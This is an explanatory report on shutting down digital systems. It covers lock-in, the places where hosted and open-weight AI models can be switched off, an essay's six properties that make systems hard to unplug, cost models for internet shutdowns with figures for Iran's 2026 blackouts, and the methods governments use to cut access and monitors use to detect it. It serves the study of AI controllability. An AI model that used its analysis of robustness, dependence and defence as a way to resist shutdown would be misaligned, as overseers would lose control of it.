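# Shutting down digital infrastructure that people depend on, and what past attempts show about switching off AI

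## What it means to shut down a digital system that people depend on

In this report, a digital system is any arrangement of computers, software and networks that does a job for its users, such as a payment network, a mobile phone service, a hospital's record software or a chatbot. Shutting one down means stopping it for some or all of its users, temporarily or permanently. Governments do this when they cut off the internet during protests, companies when they withdraw an old product, and police when they seize the servers behind a criminal network. Systems also stop by accident.

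The subject matters for AI because people often answer worries about dangerous AI by saying that it could be switched off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI could fail disastrously, accepts that this often works, since an operator can disconnect a model that runs on known machines. But the answer holds only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the components responsible, and can stop them without creating a greater hazard. Most of the record on digital shutdowns concerns the last condition, because a system that is easy to stop can still have serious consequences when it stops.

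### How a system becomes entrenched

A system is entrenched when other activities depend on it so much that removing it disrupts them. It need not be the best of its kind. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on how AI risks build up, describes lock-in as the process by which an established choice becomes difficult to reverse. Following the political scientist Paul Pierson, it attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to sunk costs, organisational routines, governance arrangements and coordination effects. Coordination effects arise when each user gains from using what everyone else uses and would lose by being the only one to leave.

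Entrenchment often begins when people build other systems on top of the first. Programmers write software that calls a service, firms sell products that contain the software, and customers arrange their work around the products. People at the end of this chain may have a hidden dependency, meaning that they do not know they rely on a system until it stops. A failure can cascade, spreading from one system to others that rely on it. With AI, entrenchment also has a large physical component. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an assessment drawing on expert interviews, points to the infrastructure and supply chains behind AI, which are costly to change once in place.

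People who rely on a system may also lose the skills to work without it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) says that relying too much on AI in health care can, in the long term, weaken clinicians' diagnostic abilities and lead whole departments to be restructured around AI systems. Staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a study in cancer care, also feared a loss of skills, especially among younger colleagues who may never get enough practice by hand. They proposed that clinicians do a set amount of work without AI, so that a radiologist, for instance, can still outline structures on a scan manually. These concerns are mostly expectations, though the British Society of Echocardiography's position statement, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, cites emerging evidence that exposure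 to AI can worsen clinicians' behaviour.

A system becomes harder to leave as people come to depend on it. Early on, leaving may mean cancelling a subscription. Later it can mean rewriting software, retraining staff and testing a replacement, perhaps when the only people who remember the old procedure have retired.

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its best-known form. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so; by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge also proposed remedies, which later writers tended to neglect. Genus and Stirling (2018) return to them in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They include keeping several options open and preferring choices with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision.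 Large units, long lead times and specialised infrastructure raise that cost. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds the tension real but far from absolute, since regulators brought many kinds of pollution under control after the industries producing it were established.

### Four kinds of halt

Shutdowns differ in who chooses them and how much warning they give.

- An **ordered stop** is a deliberate halt imposed by a government, a court or the system's owner, often at short notice.
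- An **outage** is an accidental halt that nobody chose.
- A **planned retirement** is a halt announced in advance, with time for users to move to something else.
- A **takedown** is an operation by police or companies to disable a system against its operators' will. The usual target is a botnet, a network of infected computers that obey a remote operator.

These kinds of shutdown can overlap. A planned retirement with too short a deadline feels to users like an ordered stop, and a botched retirement can end in an outage. Still, each kind teaches different lessons. An outage can show what people lose when a system disappears without warning, but not whether anyone would have had the authority or the nerve to switch it off on purpose.

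### Where an AI service can be stopped

Most users reach AI over the internet, through a hosted model that runs on its provider's or a cloud company's machines. Such a service has several off switches, and different parties control them.

The provider has the most precise way to shut off an AI model, since it can disable one model and leave the rest running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced a shutdown of this kind for two of the company's models that June. Cloud companies that resell access to a model can also cut it off. In that case, Anthropic had to ask Amazon to revoke access on Amazon's platform, according to an Amazon notice that the monitoring site IsDown copied in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

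Firms that build models into their own products also depend on them. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, lets users choose among several models. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot Availability* (2026) describes how a faulty configuration change made most of its most advanced chat models unavailable for a little over an hour on 17 June 2026. Customers could still use the remaining models. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) records that users lost access to a model again six weeks later, this time because of a fault at the company that supplied it. The two failures would have looked much alike to a programmer, though a different company was responsible each time. Even the firms that build on a model have to work to trace where they use it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies affected by the June suspension to find out which of their internal tools, sales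 platforms, customer workflows and code-management systems called the models.

Hosted models run on computers in data centres. Cutting the power to a data centre halts everything else running there too, and it may not stop the model if the provider runs copies elsewhere. Companies are also reluctant to shut down systems that earn them money, according to *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would be lethal.

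None of these switches can shut down an open-weight model, which is an AI model whose files anyone can download and run. Its publisher can delete the original files, but every downloaded copy keeps working until whoever has it stops it. A hospital that runs a copy on its own machines can keep using it during a distant provider's outage. But a government that wanted to stop the model would have to find the hospital and everyone else with a copy.

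### Why some systems are hard to unplug

*Can't we just unplug it?*, by the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut, is the fullest general account of the problem. Sourbut wrote it because officials at the British foreign ministry asked him during a visit whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The essay sets aside whether an AI would want to avoid being stopped and identifies six properties that make any system, natural or artificial, hard to stop.

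People react too late when something moves too fast or goes unnoticed. A flash flood overtakes people who have the means to escape, and a hidden reservoir of disease goes undetected until it spreads. Robustness makes the shutdown itself difficult. Software engineers treat a single point of failure as a serious flaw and design services to keep running even if someone switches off some of the machines. Anyone who wants to stop such a service must find and deal with every part of it, and Sourbut saw no clear remedy, since customers pay for that robustness.

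Sourbut compares dependence on AI with dependence on large banks, energy production and telecoms, whose removal would damage other things of value. That damage makes unplugging less attractive to whoever is deciding, and gives the people it would harm a reason to oppose the decision. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" is that intends to do the unplugging. A fifth property, defence, covers any means of deterring or responding to a shutdown attempt, from weapons to lawyers and public relations. The sixth is expansionism. Computer viruses and invasive species, for example, copy themselves faster than anyone can remove them, and often people can only protect the resources they feed on or wait until those resources run out.

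One of these properties, if strong enough, can make a system hard to shut down. Sourbut expected dependence to cause the first trouble with AI, and expected emotional attachment to matter perhaps as much as economic need. The essay argues by analogy and includes no measurements, so it cannot establish which property matters most in practice. It does explain why evidence about one obstacle cannot substitute for evidence about another. A botnet, for example, is robust and defended by its operators, but hardly any honest user would miss it. A national payment system may have one owner and one off switch, yet be nearly impossible to switch off because so many people depend on it.

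Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it belongs to. If an AI system's outputs have already gone into other software, or people have acted on them, halting the model prevents further harm but does not undo the earlier harm. They also observe that an organisation can keep full legal authority and physical access and still lose effective control, because it has no workable way to carry on without the system. In their account, spare capacity helps when it is an independent backup that keeps essential work going during a halt, but extra running copies of the dangerous system make the halt harder to achieve.

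### Questions for comparing past cases with AI

An internet blackout, a failed software update and a police raid on a botnet are all shutdowns, but none closely resembles the withdrawal of an AI model. Six questions can help readers judge how much they can learn from a given case about switching off AI.

1. Who holds the switch? A halt that one company can carry out alone is a different undertaking from one that needs several companies or governments to agree.
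2. How much notice is there? Warning gives users time to find their hidden dependencies and move.
3. Does a substitute exist? A fallback is a substitute, manual or technical, that keeps an essential function going while the main system is off. It may be paper forms or a rival product, and some researchers have proposed keeping a safer AI model in reserve.
4. Do the operators resist? Criminals rebuild their networks after a raid. A listed company usually obeys the order and calls its lawyers. Users can resist too, through circumvention, which means finding ways to reach a blocked service, such as a virtual private network (VPN) that disguises where they are.
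5. How much is stopped? The loss of one model among many resembles the loss of one brand, and the loss of every hosted model at once would be closer to a power cut.
6. Can the halt be undone? A reversible halt is easier to order on weak evidence, because a mistake costs less.

Doctors at a hospital might use a hosted model to write up their consultations, which is an ordinary use of AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting* reports that such note-taking was the only AI application that all 43 health systems in a survey were adopting. Becker's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports on another survey, of 2,174 American hospitals. Nearly a third of them already had generative AI in their electronic health records in 2024, and about another quarter planned to add it within a year.

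The model's provider, a cloud company, the supplier of the record software and the hospital's own computer department could each stop the tool, but the people on the ward may not be able to stop or overrule it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) follows a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who spends a week failing to find anyone on staff who can override the AI scheduling system. Given months of notice, the software supplier could test another model and move the hospital to it, but without notice the doctors would have to type their notes that same evening.

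For notes, that fallback is tolerable. It would be worse if the hospital had used the time saved to book more patients, and worse still if the model also read scans for radiologists who no longer practised reading them. For IVF, where hours can matter, *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* recommends written manual protocols and a copy of the system on the clinic's own premises. *Domain Knowledge Plus AI Fluency*, an article on training health workers, describes a cheaper measure, a laminated card beside an AI triage tablet. Green on the card means staff use the full model, amber means a lighter version that needs less power, and red means paper.

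The hospital would resist only mildly. It would comply, might ask for an exemption, and might find that some of its doctors had turned to a chatbot on their own phones. The scale of the halt would matter more than the resistance. If the halt covered one model, the supplier could perhaps switch to another; if it covered all hosted models, neighbouring hospitals would have the same problem and could offer little help. The provider might undo the halt in minutes, but staff would still have a backlog of paper records to enter, and nothing would reverse any harm done to patients in the meantime.

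No past shutdown matches this hospital on all six questions, and each way of studying shutdowns measures only part of what matters. A cost model can estimate the financial loss to a whole economy, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions. A count of infected computers can show whether a takedown worked, but it leaves out what honest users lose when a useful system stops. A natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control cuts off some people and not others, can isolate the effect of losing a service, but only for the people and weeks it covers.

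## Estimates of what a national internet shutdown costs

When a government shuts down a country's internet, campaigners and journalists often estimate what each day costs. Their figures usually come from a cost model, a formula that uses a few facts about the country to estimate lost gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. The best-known models give very different results. For the shutdown in Iran in January 2026, their estimates of the loss range from about $20 million to about $2 billion.

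### How the models work

The simplest method works out how much of the economy is digital and assumes that all of it stops. West (2016), in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year*, a paper for the American think tank Brookings, used this formula for a national shutdown:

direct loss = annual GDP × (days of shutdown ÷ 365) × digital share of GDP

The digital share is internet spending and investment as a percentage of GDP. Boston Consulting Group put it at 12.4% in Britain, 1.5% in Indonesia and 4.9% on average in developing countries. West then added knock-on losses, using a 2009 estimate that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. In the paper's example for the United States, this brings the total to about 2.54 times the direct loss.

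West also multiplied by the share of the population affected for a regional shutdown, and by the share of people with mobile subscriptions for a mobile shutdown. For a blocked app, West replaced the digital share with 0.23% of GDP, which is how much two economists had estimated that free services such as Google, Facebook, WhatsApp and Wikipedia together added to the American economy in 2013. West used the same 0.23% even if a government blocked only one of them. Blocks on apps and services made up $1.04 billion of West's $2.4 billion total for the year to June 2016, over three times the figure for complete national shutdowns, mainly because they lasted much longer.

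NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST) is an online calculator that uses this method. NetBlocks, which monitors internet disruptions, combined the method with one that CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation, developed for sub-Saharan Africa. For the largest economies, COST raises the old digital shares by 10% a year. For other countries, it estimates the share from indicators of internet use. The last data update that NetBlocks lists, from November 2021, used figures for 2020. Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs, runs COST on each major shutdown and adds up the results for each year.

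Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, starts from the economic benefit of using the internet more. Earlier Deloitte research on 14 countries had found that doubling mobile data use added an average of 0.5 percentage points to annual growth in GDP per person. Deloitte assumed that losing all mobile data would have an equal and opposite effect. It divided the annual effect by 365, multiplied the result by GDP per person, and added an allowance for fixed broadband that depended on how many people had it.

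Deloitte estimated that a shutdown costs $23.6 million a day per 10 million people in a highly connected country, $6.6 million with medium connectivity and $0.6 million with low connectivity. It said these figures might be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, because the research behind them measured effects over longer periods. But they could also be too low, because they assume that a loss of connectivity does as much harm as an equal gain does good, and a firm's first few messages and payments probably matter more than its extra video traffic. Using two other methods, Deloitte got $45 million and $75.2 million for highly connected countries.

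The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, tried to estimate the economic loss from past shutdowns with its NetLoss calculator. Governments often cut off the internet during unrest, and unrest itself damages the economy, so the two effects have to be separated. The Internet Society (2025) first predicts days of shutdown from elections, conflicts and earlier shutdowns. It then compares the predicted days with each country's yearly GDP, allowing for inflation, education, urbanisation and the age of the population. This separates the two effects only if elections and earlier shutdowns have no effect on the economy except through the shutdowns they predict, which is doubtful in a country whose government represses people repeatedly.

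The result is a coefficient, the estimated effect of one day of shutdown, which goes into this formula:

loss = coefficient × 100 × (annual GDP ÷ 365) × days of shutdown × type share

The type share is the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type. The Internet Society gives the example of a ten-day shutdown in India in 2021, using a coefficient of 0.0000085, a GDP of $10.2 trillion adjusted for local prices, and a type share of 35%. It estimates the loss at $83.1 million, or 0.03% of India's output over the ten days. Oddly, including the type share means that the estimated cost of a blackout falls if there are more app blocks in the same year.

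*Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024), the paper behind the calculator, warns that its results are correlations and do not establish cause. Checks with two other statistical methods also found a negative effect on GDP, but their margins of error included zero. The paper also gives two costs for a day of shutdown in India, $68 million in the text and $8,025 million in an appendix. The likely reason is that the text gives the effect as 0.003 percentage points, whereas the appendix multiplies GDP by 0.003, which is a hundred times as much. The Internet Society's later example works out at $8.3 million a day, so estimates from the same research programme differ almost a thousandfold.

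### Iran's shutdown in January 2026

Iran's government cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, during mass protests, and the blackout lasted about 20 days. *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), by ASL19, a group that works on internet freedom in Iran, provides the main figures for estimating the cost. Iran's annual GDP was $371.2 billion, or about $1.02 billion a day, and a deputy minister put the digital economy's share at about 4%.

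West's formula therefore gives a direct loss of $40.7 million a day, or $814 million over 20 days. Adding the knock-on losses raises the total to about $2.1 billion.

Deloitte's method gives different estimates for Iran depending on whether its rate is applied as a dollar amount or as a share of economic output. Tagat and colleagues report that 78.6% of Iranians use the internet, which puts Iran just inside Deloitte's medium group. The rate for that group is $6.6 million a day per 10 million people, or $59 million a day for Iran's population of about 90 million. But the average GDP per person in the group was $16,500, about four times Iran's. The rate was about 1.5% of daily output in a country with that average, and 1.5% of Iran's daily output is only $15 million.

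The results from COST and NetLoss are public. Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026) reports $37.4 million a day, citing Simon Migliano, head of research at Top10VPN. The Internet Society's *Removing links to the NetLoss Calculator* (2026) gives the NetLoss result for Iran as $1 million a day.

| Method | Loss per day | Loss over 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| NetLoss | $1 million | $20 million |
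| Deloitte, adjusted for Iran's income | $15 million | $300 million |
| COST | $37 million | $750 million |
| West, direct loss only | $41 million | $814 million |
| Deloitte, standard rate per person | $59 million | $1.2 billion |
| West, with knock-on losses | $103 million | $2.1 billion |

Iranian estimates of daily losses from this shutdown, and from the longer one that began with the war on 28 February, also vary. The communications minister put the daily loss in January at 5 trillion tomans, which ASL19 converts to $32–38 million. Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated $30–40 million in direct losses, or $70–80 million including indirect ones. Iran Daily published two lower figures. *Deputy minister* reports direct losses of $14.1 million a day to the digital sector, and *Shutdown shock* quotes an industry official who put all losses, including indirect ones, at $10–15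 million.

ASL19 treats the minister's figure, Kolahi's direct losses and its own calculation of about $40 million as consistent, but these figures support each other less than they seem to. The minister's figure included side effects, which Kolahi's did not, and the ministry has not explained its calculation. ASL19 multiplied GDP by the digital share, as in West's formula, and so assumed that digital businesses produce nothing during a shutdown. But Iran International reported during the later shutdown that domestic platforms still worked.

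The lowest and highest results in the table both look doubtful. The NetLoss figure is 0.1% of Iran's daily output, although an advertising executive quoted by ASL19 estimated that over 90% of online publishers lost at least 70% of their revenue in January. The Internet Society also found the result too low, and in June 2026 it removed links to the calculator from its main pages, began looking for the cause and advised caution in using it. At the other extreme, West's full formula implies that a tenth of the economy stopped. The Iranian estimates, from 1% to 8% of daily output, are more believable, but the range is too wide to show whether a particular shutdown was worth its cost.

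### Why the worldwide totals differ

Worldwide totals differ even more. In January 2026, the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* page put the GDP lost to shutdowns over the previous 12 months at $82,853,723. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* gives $19.7 billion, about 240 times as much.

Part of the gap comes from what each organisation counts. The Internet Society listed 96 shutdowns in 14 countries since January 2025, lasting 23,450 hours. Top10VPN counted 212 in 28 countries, lasting 120,095 hours, about five times as long. But Top10VPN's total works out at about $164,000 per hour, against $3,500 for the Internet Society, a 46-fold difference. The comparison is rough because the periods and countries do not match exactly, but it suggests that the gap comes far more from the estimated cost per hour than from the number of hours.

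Top10VPN includes complete blackouts, severe slowdowns and blocks on single platforms. If two restrictions overlap, it counts both, so a country's hours of disruption can exceed the number of hours in a year. Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of the total. That includes $3.73 billion, which Top10VPN describes as a high-level approximation, for a restriction that let only the first 16 kilobytes or so of many foreign websites load.

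A long block on one platform can have a higher estimated cost than a total blackout. CADE's *Tanzania's election-period internet shutdown cost over US $238 million, report warns* gives a COST estimate of $72.3 million for a five-day national blackout in Tanzania in 2025. The estimate for a block on the social network X, which had lasted since May, was $165.8 million, even though people can often get round such blocks with a VPN.

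The Internet Society's total is low, but some of the estimates within it may be too high. The Internet Society's *Netloss Calculator* page warns that the tool does not distinguish regional shutdowns from national ones. The tool may therefore overstate the cost of cutting off one district in India, where almost all shutdowns are regional, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026).

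The models also differ in how they treat postponed work, and none estimates how much of it people catch up on. A shopper who cannot place an order on Tuesday may place it on Thursday. West's formula and COST count Tuesday's sale as lost and do not subtract Thursday's. Top10VPN stops counting a platform block after 365 days because it assumes users will have moved elsewhere by then, but it does not adjust for people who switch sooner. NetLoss uses yearly GDP, in which a sale made two days late makes no difference, so in principle it measures only lasting losses. But the effect of a short shutdown is hard to detect in a year's GDP, and the Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* reports that 70.8% of shutdowns lasted a day or less.

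People use these estimates to argue against shutdowns, so they have a reason to prefer large numbers. NetBlocks' founder, Alp Toker, told Index on Censorship that the group built COST because "financial figures make authorities listen". The Internet Society also says such estimates matter for advocacy, though it stopped featuring its own estimates prominently because they were too low.

### Losses outside the formulas

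West called the $2.4 billion total conservative because it left out losses in tax revenue, worker productivity, and investor and customer confidence. Informal trade is also largely missing, since a market seller who takes orders by phone may not appear in official figures. The Internet Society notes that COST's African method allows for informal economies. None of the formulas assigns a monetary value to deaths or delayed medical treatment.

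In all of these models, a ten-day shutdown costs exactly ten times as much as a one-day shutdown. Deloitte itself expected longer or repeated shutdowns to do more damage than this, as firms put off investment or switch to more expensive suppliers. It cites a study of manufacturers in the American Midwest that estimated a ten-day internet outage would cost the car parts sector over $65 million, with heavier losses towards the end.

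In Iran, some of the damage may outlast the shutdown. IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* reports Kolahi's warning that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin, and that only about 3% of workers in the digital economy had insurance. If a business closes for good, its output is still lost after the connection returns. But people who find another way to trade lose less each day, so a formula that assumes the same loss every day could overestimate or underestimate the total.

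### Checks against measured activity

Few researchers have compared these estimates with what happened to an economy. *Free Discontinuity Regression* (2023) notes that West's method does not measure actual local effects, and found no academic study that did. It estimates the short-term effect of a shutdown in India by comparing places just inside and just outside its boundary, which should otherwise be similar.

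Internews' *The Price of Disruption* (2024) examined Senegal's 2023 shutdowns using data on trade, industry, unemployment and the stock market. Satellite images of night-time lights, a common stand-in for economic activity, showed a substantial decline during the shutdowns. This suggests the losses were real, but the unrest around a shutdown can also keep people at home. Adhya (2026), in *Conflict, Economic Activities and the Internet*, found that religious riots in India reduced night-time lights by 19.6% in the following year, and that faster mobile internet increased this damage by 1.2 to 5.1 percentage points. A study that ignored the riots could easily attribute their effects to a shutdown.

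Surveys of firms are another way to check these estimates. Tagat and colleagues cite a World Bank report on Myanmar in which over a third of companies said that limited internet access had severely constrained their business. The same report estimated Myanmar's losses between February and December 2021 at nearly $2.8 billion. Top10VPN's figure for that year is also $2.8 billion, so the two may not be independent.

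### Inputs that would change for an AI service

For an AI service, an analyst would first have to replace the digital share of GDP with the share of output that depends on the service. The value of that output could be much larger or smaller than what customers pay for the service. A hospital may spend little on a note-taking tool and still see fewer patients without it. The population term would also have to include people who may not know they depend on the service, such as customers of a firm whose software calls the model. National GDP may be the wrong starting point, because withdrawing a hosted model can affect many countries at once.

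An estimate for AI would need a separate term for substitutes. West's 0.23% covers a whole group of free services, so it cannot show what happens when users lose one and move to another. Losing one AI model among several could cost little after the first few days, while losing all hosted models would leave users with manual work or open-weight models. Deloitte's assumption that losses equal gains would also need testing, because staff who have forgotten how to work by hand could lose more when AI is withdrawn than they gained from adopting it. A method like NetLoss would need data from many past withdrawals.

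A basic formula for an AI service might look like this:

loss = (daily output that depends on the service × share with no substitute × days) − work completed later

An analyst would have to estimate the share with no substitute separately for each day, since it should fall as users switch to another model or do the work by hand.

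## How governments cut off the internet and how well it works

A government can cut off a whole country, one city's mobile phones or a single app. Governments have usually managed to stop the service they targeted, but their record of keeping it stopped and achieving their aim is much weaker.

### The main methods and how outsiders detect them

The internet joins tens of thousands of separate networks, whose routers constantly announce which addresses they can deliver data to, using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The bluntest way to cut people off is for an operator to withdraw its routers' announcements, which within minutes leaves computers elsewhere with no path to its customers. Outsiders can see this happen because public projects collect the announcements from around the world. IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, compares them every five minutes (IODA, *A Comparative Look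 at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, 2026). During Iran's shutdown in November 2019, the share of the country's address blocks with a public route fell from 85.1% to 54.7%, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026).

A government can also leave the routes in place and discard the traffic. In 2026 the state company that runs Iran's international gateway set its equipment to do this at the border. Between 80% and 88% of address blocks still had public routes, so anyone monitoring only the routes would have missed the shutdown. To detect this method, IODA sends test messages to devices in about 4.2 million address blocks at least once every ten minutes and records which blocks answer. In January 2026 the response from Iran fell to about 3%. IODA also uses a network telescope, which records the stray traffic that devices everywhere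 send unprompted. When a country is cut off, its share of this traffic largely disappears.

Where most people get online by phone, a government may only need to order mobile operators to stop their data service. Iran did this at night for about two weeks in September 2022, around 100 hours in total, and left fixed lines running to limit the damage. Observers can detect such a cut by looking at each operator's network separately, but a cut in one district is much harder to spot. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) points out that Iranian networks share addresses among users, which hides local disruption from outside tools, so researchers also need reports from people in the area.

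Filtering blocks particular sites or apps. A phone first looks up the numerical address for a site's name, and a filter can send back a false one. If the phone gets the right address, its opening message usually contains the site's name unencrypted, even when the rest of the connection is encrypted. The filter reads the name and breaks the connection. In tests reported in *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (2025), connections to Instagram and Telegram broke at this point, while connections to Google went through. Common VPN protocols failed silently because the filter let through only a few basic kinds of web traffic. The most direct way to detect filtering is from inside the country. OONI, a censorship-monitoring project, gives volunteers an app that tries to reach a list of sites and publishes the results.

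Slowing traffic, or throttling, can have much the same effect as a blackout. Togo slowed its internet every day from 9 am to midnight between 1 July and 5 September 2025, during protests. A simple test message may still get through a throttled network, so observers look for a fall in the amount of data while the number of connected devices stays about the same. A shift from human to automated traffic is also a clue. Aceto and colleagues found that in the week before Iran's January blackout, web traffic that looked human fell to about 35% of its peak, while automated programs made up a growing share of the total. People probably gave up on pages that would not load, while the programs kept sending requests.

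The strictest form of filtering is a whitelist, which blocks everything except the services on it. A whitelist can be hard to recognise from abroad because some services keep working. IODA found signs of one in Iran because use of Google Search and Images recovered well before use of Google Maps.

Any one of these measurements can mislead. After both of Iran's blackouts in 2026, a commercial scan of the internet found about 3.6 times as many Iranian devices as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the increase to false replies from equipment at the gateway. They also found that several networks seemed to have survived the blackout but were reachable through other countries and had never been behind the gateway. Measurements may also not show why a connection stopped, and the Internet Society finds it increasingly hard to distinguish ordered shutdowns from outages.

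### What Access Now counts

The digital rights organisation Access Now keeps a widely used count of shutdowns. *Rising repression meets global resistance*, its report on 2025 by Rosson and Anthonio, lists at least 313 in 52 countries, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95, India 65 and Pakistan 20. Armed conflict triggered 125, protests and political instability 64, elections 12 and school exams 11. Some shutdowns had two triggers and are counted under both.

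Access Now's count of shutdowns includes any deliberate disruption that makes communications inaccessible or effectively unusable for a particular population or place. A national blackout, months of throttling and a block on one messaging app can each count as one shutdown. It also treats all the interruptions in one exam period as a single shutdown. Iraq's six exam shutdowns in 2025 involved 36 nationwide interruptions and another 16 in the Kurdistan region.

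Access Now and its partners identify shutdowns by combining network measurements with news reports and personal accounts, and they expect that they missed some. Outside India, where the law requires governments to publish shutdown orders, authorities acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns.

The total can fall far short of the actual number of shutdowns, as in Russia. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* attributes 20 shutdowns in 2025 to the Russian authorities, three of them in Ukraine, but adds that there may have been hundreds or thousands. Carnegie Politika (2025) puts the average at 2,000 mobile shutdowns a month. *Towards a Russian Internet?* (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, 2026) combines Access Now's records with measurements from IODA and OONI and finds a sharp increase in disruptions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the rise does not depend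 on one organisation's way of counting.

Shutdowns are also lasting longer. At the start of 2026, 75 shutdowns in 33 countries were still in force from the year before, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier.

### Egypt and Afghanistan

A government can cut off the internet very quickly if a few companies carry most of the traffic. Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, three days after mass protests began, Egypt's main internet providers withdrew their routes one after another. About nine-tenths of the country's networks dropped off the internet in less than half an hour. The providers withdrew a few minutes apart, which the monitoring company Renesys thought looked like the result of a series of phone calls. Vodafone said that the authorities had told all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas, and that Egyptian law obliged it to comply.

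One smaller provider, Noor, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. The government kept most internet service off for five days, until 2 February, but President Hosni Mubarak still resigned nine days later. Hosted AI models also come from a small number of companies, so a government with authority over those companies could probably shut the models down about as fast.

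In Afghanistan, the government backed down from a nationwide internet shutdown within about 48 hours. The Taliban had started banning fibre-optic internet province by province in mid-September 2025, first in Balkh, where a spokesman said the ban was meant to prevent immorality. On 29 September they extended it to the whole country. Most phone service stopped too, because the mobile networks depended on the same fibre. Officials seem to have known this would happen, since one told the news agency AFP shortly beforehand that the cut would affect banking, customs and everything else, and that the country had no other way to communicate.

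Airlines cancelled flights to and from Kabul, banks could not process payments, and aid workers had to use radios and a few satellite links. The UN mission called on the Taliban to restore access, saying the cut had left the country almost completely isolated. The BBC, citing a source close to the government, reported that the prime minister had ordered the restoration on 1 October. The Taliban denied there had been a ban and blamed worn-out cables.

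About a week later, monitors detected new restrictions on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. These would have been easier to keep in place, since airports and banks can operate without social media.

### Iran's two blackouts in 2026

Iran kept its people offline far longer. The January blackout began on the evening of the 8th, and traffic fell almost to nothing in a little over two hours. At first the blackout also disabled landlines, the special SIM cards that give favoured users unfiltered access, and the domestic network that Iran had built to keep local services running without international connections. Project Ainita, which studies Iran's internet, judged that the authorities had acted in a rush, according to IODA. Approved services on the domestic network began to return on 18 January. International traffic recovered in the last week of the month, but only to about a quarter of its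 previous level.

The second blackout began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted until 26 May. Most accounts give its length as 88 days, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 because their data show only a partial cut on the first day. According to Vesteinsson's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026), it was the longest national shutdown in the 16 years of Freedom House's annual survey of internet freedom. The domestic network kept working this time, though the Associated Press article *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports complaints of poor service and heavy censorship.

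The government also let some people stay connected. According to heise online's *White SIM cards*, a government spokeswoman said access was only for those who "can carry our voice to others". In April the government launched Internet Pro, a paid service for approved businesses and professions. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) found traces of it in network data, including a small rise in the use of Google Maps, which did not work on the domestic network. DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026) describes a daily limit on foreign traffic. Subscribers paid five times the normal price and had to consent to surveillance. Others could turn to the black market, where the price of a gigabyte of uncensored access rose from about 100,000 rials to between 4 and 7 million, according to *The price of access*.

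These exemptions probably helped the blackout last. They reduced the harm to officials and to some of the businesses best placed to complain, which the Taliban's cut had not done.

Satellite internet was harder for the state to control. A Starlink terminal connects directly to a satellite, so its traffic does not pass through the national gateway. The authorities jammed Starlink's signals, and a man they accused of having a terminal died as a result of his violent arrest. Other governments have also begun to target satellite links. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 such shutdowns in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) reports a warning from Iran's deputy communications minister that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead.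 That would stop hospitals and water pumps, while terminals with batteries would keep working. Digital Impact Lab thinks the minister was mainly trying to discourage people from buying terminals.

Ending the blackout took a political fight. According to Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026), President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a committee on internet policy on 12 May, and it voted 9–2 on 25 May to restore access. The next day an administrative court suspended the committee's powers, but the restoration went ahead. The president's office then published a national survey in which 8.2% of people wanted to keep the restrictions as they were, just over half wanted the access they had before January, and 37.7% wanted no restrictions.

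Internet traffic recovered more slowly than connectivity. NetBlocks soon put connectivity, meaning how many devices can connect, at 86% of its earlier level, but the network company Kentik measured traffic at about 40% of normal on the second day and 60% by 28 May. Filterwatch suspects the authorities were deliberately holding traffic down, while the head of the state gateway company said recovery would take several days. Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* reported that by September international access was back to its earlier level, which still left many popular sites blocked. Users still reported disruptions that month.

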